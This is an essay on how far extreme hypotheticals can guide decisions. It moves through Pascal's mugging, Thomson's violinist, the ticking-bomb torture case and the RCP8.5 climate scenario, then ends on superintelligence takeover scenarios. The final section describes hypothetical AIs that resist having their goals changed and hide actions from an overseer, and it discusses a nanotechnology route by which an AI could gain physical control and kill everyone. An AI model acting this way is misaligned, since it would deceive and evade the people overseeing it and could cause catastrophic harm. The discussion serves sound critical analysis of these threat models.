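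Pascal's mugging is a harder problem. In it, someone gets what they want by threatening a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises this objection to its own principle that a large enough potential disaster justifies concern at a low probability. It replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim in that case are far from tiny. That leaves the problem unsolved for cases where the probabilities are tiny. Ord and colleagues say that their method could fail only if decision theory did, but some philosophers doubt that we should follow expected utility when the probabilities are extremely small.

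How much we need to investigate a risk depends on the stakes. A one in a million chance of losing a £300,000 house is an expected loss of 30 pence, which is too little to justify a study. When the stakes are high enough to justify more work, we can do more research without banning the activity. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and other nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, a physicist who worked on the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had told the team directly what the data were for. The team found that fusion was less likely than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed.

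## The violinist and the ticking bomb

Two famous thought experiments in ethics show that a scenario's usefulness for decisions may depend little on whether it breaks a law of nature. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's story about a violinist is medically fanciful, yet it exposes a gap in a common argument against abortion. The ticking bomb scenario is physically possible, but anyone who bases a torture policy on it assumes that officials have knowledge they hardly ever have.

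### A right to life and the use of someone's kidneys

In *A Defense of Abortion*, Thomson (1971) examined an argument that goes roughly as follows. Every person has a right to life, and a fetus is a person. A woman has a right to decide what happens in and to her body, but the right to life is stronger, so abortion is wrong. Thomson didn't believe that a fetus is a person from conception, but she granted that premise to see whether the conclusion would follow.

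Thomson asks you to imagine waking up in bed, back to back with a famous unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, and only you have the right blood type to help him. The Society of Music Lovers has therefore kidnapped you and connected his circulation to yours, so that your kidneys clean his blood. He will recover in nine months, but he will die if you unplug yourself before then. It would be very kind to stay, but most readers think you don't have to. Thomson then has the hospital director insist that you stay for the rest of your life, because violinists are persons and the right to life outweighs your right to decide what happens to your body. This is the argument against abortion with the violinist in place of the fetus, so if you reject it here, it can't be sound as it stands.

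Thomson traces the mistake to the idea of a right to life. Some people think it includes a right to the bare minimum one needs to stay alive. But Thomson says that even if only the touch of Henry Fonda's hand could save her, she would have no right to it. Others think it is only a right not to be killed. Unplugging the violinist kills him but does him no injustice, since nobody gave him a right to your kidneys. Perhaps, then, the right to life is a right not to be killed unjustly. An opponent of abortion would then have to show both that the fetus is a person and that abortion is unjust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the story separates a right to life from a right to what life requires, which people had confused.

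Doctors will probably never meet this patient. It would be extraordinary if only one person in the world had the right blood, and nobody has kept two adults joined for nine months. Two people can share a circulation for shorter periods, though. In 1954, surgeons in Minneapolis began connecting children to a parent's bloodstream during heart operations, so that the parent's lungs supplied oxygen to both.

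Thomson's distinction doesn't depend on the physiology in her example, because it also applies to a physically possible case. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, asked a court in Pittsburgh to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the donation, and McFall died soon afterwards. Nobody doubted that McFall had a right to life. The judge was ruling on law rather than morality, but likewise distinguished that right from a claim on another person's body.

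Making the violinist story more realistic could even undermine it. Hospitals already had dialysis machines in 1971, and a violinist with access to one wouldn't need your kidneys. The conclusion depends on his having no other way to survive, which is an ordinary condition, though most kidney patients in rich countries don't meet it.

### How pregnancy differs

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with pregnancy. The music lovers kidnapped you, whereas most pregnant women chose to have sex. Mary Anne Warren, who defended abortion, argued in 1973 that the story therefore supports abortion only after rape. According to this objection, someone who knowingly risks creating a dependent person owes that person help.

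Thomson replies that a woman who opens a window to air a stuffy room hasn't given a burglar the right to stay, even though she knew burglars exist. But a burglar is doing wrong and could look after himself outside, so her example leaves out the dependence the critics care about.

Boonin (1997) gives a better answer in *A Defense of "A Defense of Abortion"* by separating responsibility for someone's existence from responsibility for their being in need, given that they exist. A driver who injures a pedestrian is responsible for the need, because the pedestrian would otherwise have been healthy, but parents could not have conceived the same child without its needing a womb. If a doctor saved the violinist's life years ago with the only available drug, knowing that it would eventually damage his kidneys, she is responsible for his being alive, but it is hard to see why she now owes him the use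 of her own kidneys. Critics can reply that parents owe their children more than doctors owe their patients, and many legal systems make a father support a child he tried not to conceive. But that support is financial, and no court makes him donate a kidney.

Philippa Foot objected in 1984 that unplugging the violinist lets an existing disease take its course, whereas a fetus is usually in no danger until someone intervenes. How much this difference matters may depend on the method of abortion, since a drug that makes the lining of the womb break down is more like unplugging than an operation that injures the fetus directly.

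The burden differs too. Few pregnancies require nine months in bed, so the story might persuade people by exaggerating what pregnancy demands. Thomson thinks that if the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, you ought to let him use them, though he would still have no right to them. So the length of the stay affects what you ought to do, but not the distinction between the two rights.

Making the violinist story medically accurate would remove none of these differences. Because of them, a legislature deciding when to permit abortion can't simply copy the verdict about the violinist into a statute. But even if the critics are right on every point, the legislature can't rely on the short argument from the right to life either, because the critics are supplying the extra premises that Thomson said that argument needed.

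### What the ticking bomb takes as known

The philosopher Michael Walzer published an early version of the ticking-bomb case in 1973. In it, a political leader authorises the torture of a captured rebel who "knows or probably knows" where his side has hidden bombs in apartment buildings. McMahan's *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* recounts how later writers replaced the bombs with a nuclear bomb, made it certain that the captive knows where it is, and made torture the only hope. In Henry Shue's essay *Torture* (1978), quoted in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* (2009), a fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in Paris. There is no time to evacuate anyone, and nobody can find the device without torturing him.

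None of this conflicts with physics. But the officials have to know that the bomb exists, that they are holding the right person, that he knows where the bomb is, and that he will tell the truth under torture soon enough for them to act. In the story, the decision is also a single exception by people who don't normally torture anyone.

In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, Luban (2005) discusses a real case that looks similar. In 1995, police in the Philippines tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker for weeks and were surprised that he survived. The torture revealed an al-Qaeda plot to bomb eleven American airliners, but the police knew of no specific al-Qaeda plot when they started, so they could not have used this one to justify their decision. If there had been no plot, or if he had known nothing about it, they would have had the same evidence and would presumably have done the same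 thing.

Luban offers more realistic scenarios. In one, the authorities think one of fifty captives at Guantánamo might know where Osama bin Laden is hiding, but they don't know which one. Torturing all fifty would mean torturing forty-nine people who don't know where he is.

We can easily calculate what happens when we relax the stipulations. The percentages in this table are invented, and the last two columns are averages over many cases.

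| Chance that the bomb exists | Chance that the prisoner knows where, if it exists | Chance that torture works in time, if he knows | People tortured for each bomb found | Of these, people with nothing to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20 | 15 |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 500 | 490 |

Only the first row is the ticking-bomb case. Someone who would authorise torture there might not authorise it in the third row, and the original story doesn't help them decide. Luban adds that if only the numbers count, torturing a prisoner's child in front of him could also be justified.

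### Why the exception needs an institution

The assumption that torture will stay exceptional is hard to reconcile with the assumption that it will work in time. Shue (2006) argues in *Torture in Dreamland* that torturers would need training and practice to get accurate information within hours, and that only an organisation that tortures people regularly could provide them. Amateurs would be much less likely to succeed.

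In 1978 Shue allowed that torture might be justified in the Paris case, but warned that artificial cases make bad ethics. By 2006 he thought he had conceded too much, because the case assumes conditions that seldom hold and leaves out the organisation that torture would require in practice. Wilkes made a similar complaint about bodies rather than institutions. She argued that philosophers who imagine people splitting like amoebas change one fact and assume that everything connected with it can stay the same.

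Luban asks who would teach the techniques, who would pay for research into better ones, and whether some doctors would specialise in keeping prisoners alive until they talked. He also points out that the official who agonises over whether a case is a real emergency is seldom the person in the room with the prisoner. In large organisations, superiors tend to leave the details to their subordinates, which spares them from knowing about any wrongdoing. At Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, military intelligence officers gave guards orders as vague as making sure a prisoner had a bad night.

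His historical examples are discouraging. By his account, Israeli interrogators who had permission to use limited physical pressure were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives before the Supreme Court intervened in 1999. In Argentina's Dirty War, the military had a real deadline, because terrorist cells fled once a member had been missing for forty-eight hours. Many of the torturers had qualms at first, but by the end young officers were kidnapping and torturing people for sport. These examples don't prove that every government would go the same way, because a list of failures leaves out any programme that stayed small. But anyone proposing such a policy needs some reason to expect it to stay narrow, which is only an assumption in the ticking-bomb story.

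### The case as a test of an absolute ban

McMahan thinks the critics misunderstand the purpose of the case. An absolute moral prohibition forbids torture in every conceivable situation, so a single situation in which torture would be permissible refutes it, however unlikely. Historical details would only distract from the question. A review of Uwe Steinhoff's *On the Ethics of Torture* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his extravagant cases as having a similar purpose. Steinhoff thinks that for any act someone considers always wrong, we can conceive of a scenario in which a reasonable person would have to allow it.

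McMahan replies to the objection about certainty that all defensive violence involves some uncertainty. A police officer who shoots a gunman can't be sure the gun is loaded, but few people conclude that such shootings are never justified. He accepts that torture generally carries a much greater risk of harming the wrong person, but considers this a difference of degree. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks uncertainty alone rules out torture, but it is less useful to a minister drafting a policy, because the rows of the table also differ only in degree.

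McMahan's own objection to the case is that the thousands of potential victims mislead us about why torture would be permissible. In his version, the terrorist has ordered his subordinates to torture one innocent person somewhere, and torturing the terrorist is the only way to find out where. McMahan thinks this could be permissible even if the terrorist would suffer more than the victim would have, because he is responsible for the fact that someone must suffer. If so, the number of lives at stake was not the main justification in the original case either. Anyone who accepts this explanation also has a reason not to torture the forty-nine captives or the prisoner's child, since they are not responsible for the threat.

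Absolutists can resist McMahan's argument. Walzer's leader believes that torture is always wrong and orders it anyway. Readers who share that belief can agree that a good leader would give the order and still insist that he does wrong by giving it. The case therefore refutes an absolute ban only for readers who judge that he does nothing wrong. Bernard Williams, whom Luban quotes, instead held that some situations are so monstrous that it is insane to expect moral reasoning to produce an answer.

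Someone who rejects the absolute ban on torture need not accept a policy of torture. The law professor Alan Dershowitz proposed that judges should issue torture warrants. Steinhoff (2006), in *Torture*, argues against Dershowitz, although he thinks torture can be justified even in what he calls Dirty Harry cases. The name comes from a 1971 film in which a policeman tortures a kidnapper into revealing where a girl is buried, but she is already dead. McMahan argued in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* (2008) that torture can be justified in principle, but that the law should forbid it without exception. So two of the firmest defenders of the ticking-bomb case do not draw the conclusion about policy that worries Luban.

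### From an imagined case to a real decision

Dancy (1985), in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, asks what entitles us to carry a verdict from an imaginary case to a real one. One problem is that the verdict may be about either a prima facie duty (W. D. Ross's term for a consideration that counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed) or a duty proper, which is what we ought to do after weighing everything. The ticking bomb case might show that saving lives counts in favour of torture without showing that it is ever enough to justify torture in practice.

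Another problem is that a real case may share every feature that explained our verdict on the imaginary one and still differ in a way that matters. Suppose a man ought to return a borrowed ladder on Friday because he promised to. If the owner now plans to use it for a burglary, the man should probably keep the ladder, even though he made the same promise. Nobody thinking about the first case would have listed the owner's honesty as relevant. Similarly, someone thinking about a lone official and a bomb has no reason to list training programmes and chains of command.

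Dancy concludes that it is hopeless to extract principles from imaginary cases and apply them to real ones. This is a serious problem for a torture policy based on the ticking bomb, but not for Thomson's main result. She used the violinist to reject a principle, and one exception refutes a principle that is supposed to hold in every case.

But some principles may be meant only for the actual world. Jakob Elster discusses this objection in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011). If moral principles are meant to guide what we do here, perhaps it doesn't matter that they fail in worlds with ray guns. Someone who says that officials must never torture may mean it as a rule for real officials, who hardly ever know what the officials in the ticking bomb story know. If so, the story gives little reason to change the rule. We can't defend the principle that a right to life includes a right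 to whatever one needs to live in the same way, because McFall's case was real.

Elster also considers the objection that we formed our moral judgements in ordinary life and can't trust them in cases far from it. Physical possibility is a poor guide to how far a case is from ordinary life. We know a good deal about illness, strangers and our own bodies, so the violinist case is less remote than it looks. But hardly anyone has ever been certain what a prisoner was hiding, and our sense that torture would work quickly may come mostly from films.

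James Wilson, in *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016), borrows two terms from the study of real experiments. An experiment has internal validity if it tests what it is meant to test, and external validity if its result also holds outside the experiment. A perfectly run drug trial on young adults may still be a poor guide to treating a frail patient who takes six other medicines. On this account, the violinist is a good test of whether the two rights are the same, and critics are disputing its external validity for pregnancy. The ticking bomb may be a good test of an absolute moral ban, but it has little external validity for policy, because a policy must account for the mistakes and institutions the story leaves out.

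Just as doctors who doubt a trial's external validity can look for evidence about patients like their own, governments can look at what happened when officials were allowed exceptions. In 1999, the Israeli Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no general authority to use physical pressure, but that an interrogator who used it in an emergency might plead necessity if prosecuted. Shue had similarly argued in 1978 that torture should stay illegal and that anyone who thought it justified should have to defend it in court. Under such a rule, an interrogator has to show that there was an emergency, whereas a warrant system would rely on officials' judgement beforehand. But human rights groups later reported that superiors were approving "necessity" interrogations in advance, and prosecutors almost never brought the charges that would have tested the defence.

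## The highest-emissions climate scenario

The ticking bomb case can be a fair test of an absolute ban on torture and still be a poor basis for policy. Climate researchers have had a similar dispute about RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions keep rising until 2100. It involves an enormous expansion of coal use, which few energy researchers now expect. Only some of the conclusions people have drawn from the scenario depend on that expansion.

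### What the 8.5 means

RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway, a projected course of greenhouse gas concentrations that research groups feed into climate models. The 8.5 in RCP8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre, relative to pre-industrial times. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) describes radiative forcing as the net change in the balance between incoming solar and outgoing heat radiation at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, so a forcing of 8.5 is roughly like making the Sun 3.5 per cent brighter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 4.

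Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) built the scenario at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, and describe it in *RCP 8.5*. They started with a story about a divided world without climate policy. The population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, and countries rely mostly on their own fuels. Energy use per dollar of output falls by 0.5 per cent a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000.

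A computer model then calculated the cheapest way to supply this world with energy. Riahi and colleagues assumed that renewable energy would get less than 10 per cent cheaper each time its capacity doubled, but solar panels have become at least 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling. Ten doublings would cut the price to 35 per cent of its starting level at a 10 per cent rate, and to 11 per cent at a 20 per cent rate. Because the assumed price of renewables was so high, the model's cheapest option was fossil fuels. Over the century, energy demand almost triples, coal use rises almost tenfold, and annual greenhouse gas emissions triple.

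### How the high end became "business as usual"

According to Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, researchers chose RCP8.5 as a high scenario, to represent the top tenth of those that existed in 2007. This didn't mean that it had a 10 per cent chance of happening, because nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely.

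But Riahi and colleagues also called RCP8.5 a "high-emission business as usual scenario". In their field, the phrase can mean only that a scenario contains no climate policy, but most other people take it to mean what will happen if we carry on as we are. Many researchers studying the effects of climate change adopted the label. For example, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a 2020 article about coral reefs, describes RCP8.5 as a "business-as-usual" scenario without future efforts to reduce emissions. The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment, published in 2018, often compared damage under RCP8.5 and the milder RCP4.5. Readers could easily take the difference as the benefit of climate policy.

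### Is there enough coal?

In 2013, Justin Ritchie, a teaching assistant at the University of British Columbia, noticed that coal use in high-emissions climate scenarios began rising sharply around 2040. According to BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017), his search for the reason grew into his doctoral research. In *The 1000 GtC coal question*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) traced the increase to old estimates that counted all the coal geologists had identified rather than the part that people could recover. Energy modellers had therefore treated coal as an almost unlimited substitute for oil and gas.

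The old estimates implied that there was enough coal for 300 years or more at the current rate of use. If coal use instead rose by the same percentage every year and was ten times higher after a century, the world would burn in that century an amount that would have lasted about 390 years at the original rate. A 300-year supply would run out after 90 years. Post Carbon Institute's *Coal Is a Dinosaur and so is the growth economy* (2017) reports Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's finding that estimates of recoverable coal had fallen by two-thirds since the 1990s. With the same growth in use, a supply a third as large would run out after 52 years.

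Riahi and colleagues acknowledged that their scenario, RCP8.5, used more fossil fuel than the reserves of the time contained. This doesn't make it physically impossible, because reserves are only the known deposits that people can extract at current prices with current technology, and they grow when prices rise or mining improves. Resources also include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract today.

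The economic objection is harder to answer, because it is unclear why anyone would pay to dig up less accessible coal while the alternatives get cheaper. In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made the best-known case against using RCP8.5 as a baseline. They wrote that it would require coal use to increase fivefold by the end of the century, and that this would take more coal than some estimates of recoverable reserves. (Riahi and colleagues' tenfold increase starts from 2000, and coal use had grown by more than half since then.) Hausfather and Peters argued that existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming by 2100, whereas RCP8.5 implied nearly 5 °C. They did not object to studying the worst case, but they wanted researchers to stop presenting it as the likely one.

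Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. According to Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, they found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of the scenario's. They also considered RCP8.5 the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies, and pointed out that many decisions depend on the next few decades rather than on 2100.

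The match up to 2020 is weak evidence for the coal take-off that puzzled Ritchie, because the take-off comes later and emissions in the different scenarios had not yet diverged much. The claim about 2050 would matter more, but it depends on forecasts. ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming*, a summary of the same paper, puts likely emissions from 2030 to 2050 between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. It predicts that processes the projections leave out, such as thawing permafrost, will bring the outcome closer to RCP8.5.

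### The new scenarios

Climate modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations every six or seven years, and a project called ScenarioMIP designs the scenarios. For the current round, CMIP7, ScenarioMIP has dropped SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues judge the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions.

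Van Vuuren and colleagues' new top scenario, High, has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, countries roll back their climate policies and put up trade barriers, and renewables get cheaper more slowly. They say High is not business as usual. Another scenario, Medium, continues the policies in force in 2025, but they don't present it as the most likely future either. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) compared the scenarios using a simple climate model.

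| | SSP5-8.5 | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | about 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Central estimate of warming in 2100 | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.9 °C |

The High scenario still uses considerably more fossil fuel than today's reserves contain, though less than estimated resources. Van Vuuren and colleagues evidently don't think exceeding reserves is enough to rule out a scenario.

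High also has the background condition that more than 3 °C of warming does no harm to harvests or economic growth, which is almost certainly false. Van Vuuren and colleagues left the effects of climate change on society out of all their scenarios for a good reason. Other researchers will use the results to estimate the harm and would otherwise count it twice. But they acknowledge that High is plausible only if these effects are left out. Judging how likely its emissions are therefore requires asking whether an economy damaged by warming would go on burning enough fuel to produce them.

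Critics objected to the new set of scenarios before its final publication. In 2025 a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute complained that nobody had formally assessed which scenario was the highest plausible one. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that plausibility is a subjective judgement, and they assign no probabilities.

The retirement of SSP5-8.5 became a political story in May 2026. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) quote a post by President Trump saying that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The post treats the scenario as a forecast, but RCP8.5 described what would follow from certain assumptions. We can stop believing those assumptions without finding any mistake in what followed from them.

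Hausfather estimates that real progress in cutting emissions accounts for about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and current policies. He attributes the rest to the old baseline never having been very likely. His explanation is reasonable, but the public's misunderstanding of the baseline is excusable because the scenario's designers had called it business as usual.

### Similar warming without the coal

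Showing that the scenario's coal use is impossible doesn't rule out its level of warming, because there is more than one way to reach a forcing of 8.5 W/m². As the planet warms, land and oceans may absorb a smaller share of our carbon dioxide, and thawing permafrost may release more. These carbon-cycle feedbacks would raise atmospheric concentrations even if human emissions stayed the same.

Sarofim and colleagues estimated how much difference the feedbacks make. They took 10,000 projections of emissions, based on experts' views about population, economic growth and technology, and ran each through 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. The chance that emissions in 2100 would exceed those of SSP5-8.5 was only 0.03 per cent. The chance that forcing would exceed 8.5 watts per square metre was 0.5 per cent, more than fifteen times higher, rising to about 7 per cent by 2150. Sarofim and colleagues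 warn that such extremes are hard to estimate. Their model leaves out permafrost, so the true chance of high forcing may be somewhat greater.

The climate may also be more sensitive than expected, so that the same forcing causes more warming. Hausfather calculates a 5 per cent chance that High leads to more than 4.4 °C of warming by 2100. That is close to the central estimate for SSP5-8.5, even though High has half the emissions. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of scenario modellers, also says warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

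In earlier CMIP rounds, modellers fed fixed concentrations of carbon dioxide into their models, which hid much of the uncertainty about feedbacks. Most CMIP7 simulations will start from emissions instead and calculate the concentrations. This makes it easier to separate what people might do from how the planet might respond.

Roger Pielke Jr., a longstanding critic of RCP8.5, suspects that the new scenarios will bring it back under another name. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), he attacks a *New York Times* article in which Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells called the new projections alarming. He would be right to worry if people began treating 4.4 °C as the expected result of High, or High as the expected future. But a planner can prepare for 4.4 °C as an unlikely result of an unlikely scenario without assuming a tenfold increase in coal use.

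### What the coal matters for

Even if nobody will ever burn as much coal as RCP8.5 requires, we can still use the scenario to learn how the climate responds to strong forcing, because a molecule of carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat wherever it came from. SSP5-8.5 reaches about the same forcing as RCP8.5 with a smaller, richer population. Modellers also run a standard experiment in which carbon dioxide quadruples overnight. No economy could cause this, but the experiment is useful because the response is large enough to stand out from natural variation.

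A high-emissions scenario can also help researchers study lower-emissions ones. If a model passes 3 °C of warming in 2060 under RCP8.5, researchers can use the heatwaves and rainfall it simulates then as a guide to a world that reaches 3 °C in 2110. They can then estimate the damage at each level of warming without deciding how likely any level is. Sarofim and colleagues recommended keeping an 8.5 scenario in CMIP7 partly for this reason, but ScenarioMIP decided against it.

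This has limits. Coal smoke contains sulphur, which cools the climate and affects regional rainfall, so a study of rainfall may depend on how clean the power stations are. Riahi and colleagues assumed the stations would become very clean. Sea level is a bigger problem, because oceans and ice sheets take centuries to respond to warming. The sea would be higher if the world reached 3 °C slowly than if it did so quickly.

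A port's managers can stress-test its sea wall by asking whether a rise in sea level of, say, a metre and a half would merely let some waves over the wall or make it collapse and flood the hospital. The answer doesn't depend on how much coal is burned. The managers do need to know that the sea could rise that far during the life of the wall, but feedbacks, a sensitive climate or melting ice sheets could cause such a rise. If it could happen by 2150 but not by 2100, the test is still useful for a wall that will last until 2150.

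The test doesn't determine how high the port should build its wall. Sarofim and colleagues point out that an unnecessarily high wall wastes money, and that excessive pessimism could lead people to abandon homes they could have kept. For such decisions, they suggest that a forcing of 6, which has a 25 per cent chance of being exceeded in 2100, may be more suitable than 8.5.

Expected damage is a different case, because it weights each outcome by its probability. The table combines Sarofim and colleagues' probabilities for 2100 with invented figures for flood damage in one city that year.

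| Forcing in 2100 | Probability | Damage if it happens | Contribution to expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.5 | 32% | £10 million | £3.2 million |
| 4.5 to 6 | 43% | £20 million | £8.6 million |
| 6 to 7 | 17.8% | £40 million | £7.1 million |
| 7 to 8.5 | 6.7% | £70 million | £4.7 million |
| Above 8.5 | 0.5% | £120 million | £0.6 million |

The expected damage is about £24 million. A city that used 8.5 as its baseline would estimate £120 million, five times too high, entirely because it treated the coal-heavy future as the normal one. If the city had instead used the probabilities and later learned that forcing could not exceed 8.5, its estimate would fall by only about £250,000.

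The bottom row would matter far more if the damage there were catastrophic. Damage of £10 billion would add £50 million to the expected damage, more than all the other rows together. The city would then need to know whether the probability was 0.5 per cent or only 0.03 per cent. To find out, it would have to estimate how much coal people are likely to burn and how strong the feedbacks are.

A government deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions can make the same mistake when it chooses a baseline. In Hausfather's calculations, a new scenario called Low, which has much stricter policies, leads to 1.8 °C of warming by 2100. Those policies seem to prevent 2.9 °C of warming if the baseline is SSP5-8.5, but they prevent 1.1 °C if the baseline is Medium, which continues today's policies.

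## A superintelligence with power over matter

Other causes could warm the planet as much as it warms in RCP8.5, even if nobody burned the coal that scenario assumes. People who worry about artificial intelligence make a similar argument about a more extreme scenario, in which a superintelligence takes physical control of the world. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Critics say that nobody has explained how it would gain power over matter. Defenders reply that the details make little difference, because something so clever would find a way.

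### The paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change this goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom used the example to argue that an artificial mind need not have human motives, however intelligent it is. Later in the paper, he used it to illustrate what could happen if well-meaning programmers got the goal wrong. The machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He concluded that designers must give a superintelligence good goals from the start.

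Giving the same goal to a weak system shows which of these points depend on extreme power. Suppose a stationery company uses a program to order wire and scores it by the number of paperclips the factory makes. The program orders as much wire as it can and hides the orders from a manager who would cancel them. Like Bostrom's machine, it has a worthless goal and a reason to avoid correction, but the company can refuse to pay the invoices. The point about motives therefore holds without extreme power, but the advice to get the goals right from the start depends on it. The company can fix its program later, whereas nobody could fix a machine that already controlled the planet.

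Bostrom gave only brief reasons for expecting such power, in what he called a "cartoonish sketch". He thought a superintelligence would do research much better than people, and would therefore quickly develop any technology we can now foresee. His examples include molecular manufacturing (building things by positioning individual molecules), weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and space probes that reproduce themselves. He also thought AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years.

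In the most extreme part of the story, the AI pulls the whole Earth apart for its metal, which would take more energy than the planet receives from the Sun in 40 million years. Whether this is possible makes little difference to an AI designer, because factories covering the land would be enough to kill us.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, gave a more specific scenario in *AGI ruin* (2022). In it, an AI with internet access but no body designs biological molecules and gets unsuspecting people to make and combine them. This produces tiny machines that build better machines. The last generation copies itself using sunlight, spreads around the world and kills everyone.

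Yudkowsky was answering the objection that a computer program can't overpower us because it has no hands. He argues that a sufficiently capable system with any reasonable way of influencing the world could gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure. He usually gives nanotechnology as the example because he thinks detailed analysis has established "physically attainable lower bounds" on what nanotechnology could do. By this he means that a superintelligence should manage at least that much and might find something better.

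A lower bound has to be something we know is achievable, though. Some bacteria run on sunlight and can copy themselves within hours, so self-replicating molecular machines are physically possible. But Yudkowsky's machines would have to be much tougher and more controllable than any bacterium, and the existence of bacteria doesn't show that anyone can build such machines.

Yudkowsky has also defended the assumption that an AI has unlimited power as cautious engineering. He argues that if an AI would hurt us once it had magic, its design is flawed, even though magic doesn't exist. This is like stress-testing a sea wall against an unlikely flood, and the argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology being possible. The assumption is less cautious when we are choosing safeguards, because designers who believe that an AI could escape from any computer and defeat any guard will see no point in locks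 and guards, which might well stop a weaker system.

### Drexler's factories and Smalley's fingers

The nanotechnology in both scenarios goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, separates two of his ideas. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described small, mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. He later analysed "nanofactories", machines the size of a desktop printer or larger, in which arrays of molecular devices would bring reactive molecules together in a programmed order. He is less certain of his analysis of the assemblers. His work therefore gives weaker support to Yudkowsky's scenario, because machines that drift around the world copying themselves have more in common with assemblers than with nanofactories.

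Drexler calculated that such production systems could double in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would become about a billion tonnes after 40 doublings, in under five days, but energy would run short first. Making a kilogram of diamond from the carbon dioxide in the air takes at least 33 million joules, so the fortieth doubling alone would need about 500 times the world's electricity output. The machines could get that much power from sunlight only by spreading over an enormous area, which would slow them down. Even if they doubled only once a week, though, they would reach a billion tonnes in nine months.

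The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley objected to the assemblers in 2001 and debated them with Drexler in 2003. His "fat fingers" objection is that an assembler controlling a chemical reaction would have to hold several neighbouring atoms as well as the one it is placing. Its fingers are also made of atoms, so that many won't fit in a space a nanometre across. His "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom may bond to the finger and not come off.

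Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He noted that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in our cells, bring molecules together in the right position, where they react by ordinary chemistry. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes need water and could not make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his factories would be dry and would position molecules mechanically. Smalley's objections are strong against a machine that can build anything atom by atom, but weaker against one that makes a few hard materials by well-chosen reactions. Only experiments can show whether enough suitable reactions exist.

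Official reviews did not settle the matter. According to GiveWell, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not think they could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of a real system. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed work that such machines were possible. In interviews, Drexler and his fellow researcher Chris Phoenix said that a dangerous or transformative version might arrive within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement about how to proceed. A decade later there is still no nanofactory, but the forecast has not really been tested because the heavy investment never came.

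Drexler also said that replicators able to consume the Earth's resources would not arise by accident, because someone would have to design them. This reduces the worry about industrial accidents, but it doesn't rule out a superintelligence designing them on purpose.

### Ten months with diamond

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a physicist who writes as titotal looked into how far this research had got. The title is Yudkowsky's phrase for the final generation of machines, and "diamondoid" usually refers to a family of very stable molecules built from diamond-like cages of carbon. The main effort to build with such materials was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030 using mechanosynthesis, which means pushing molecules into place instead of letting them collide at random.

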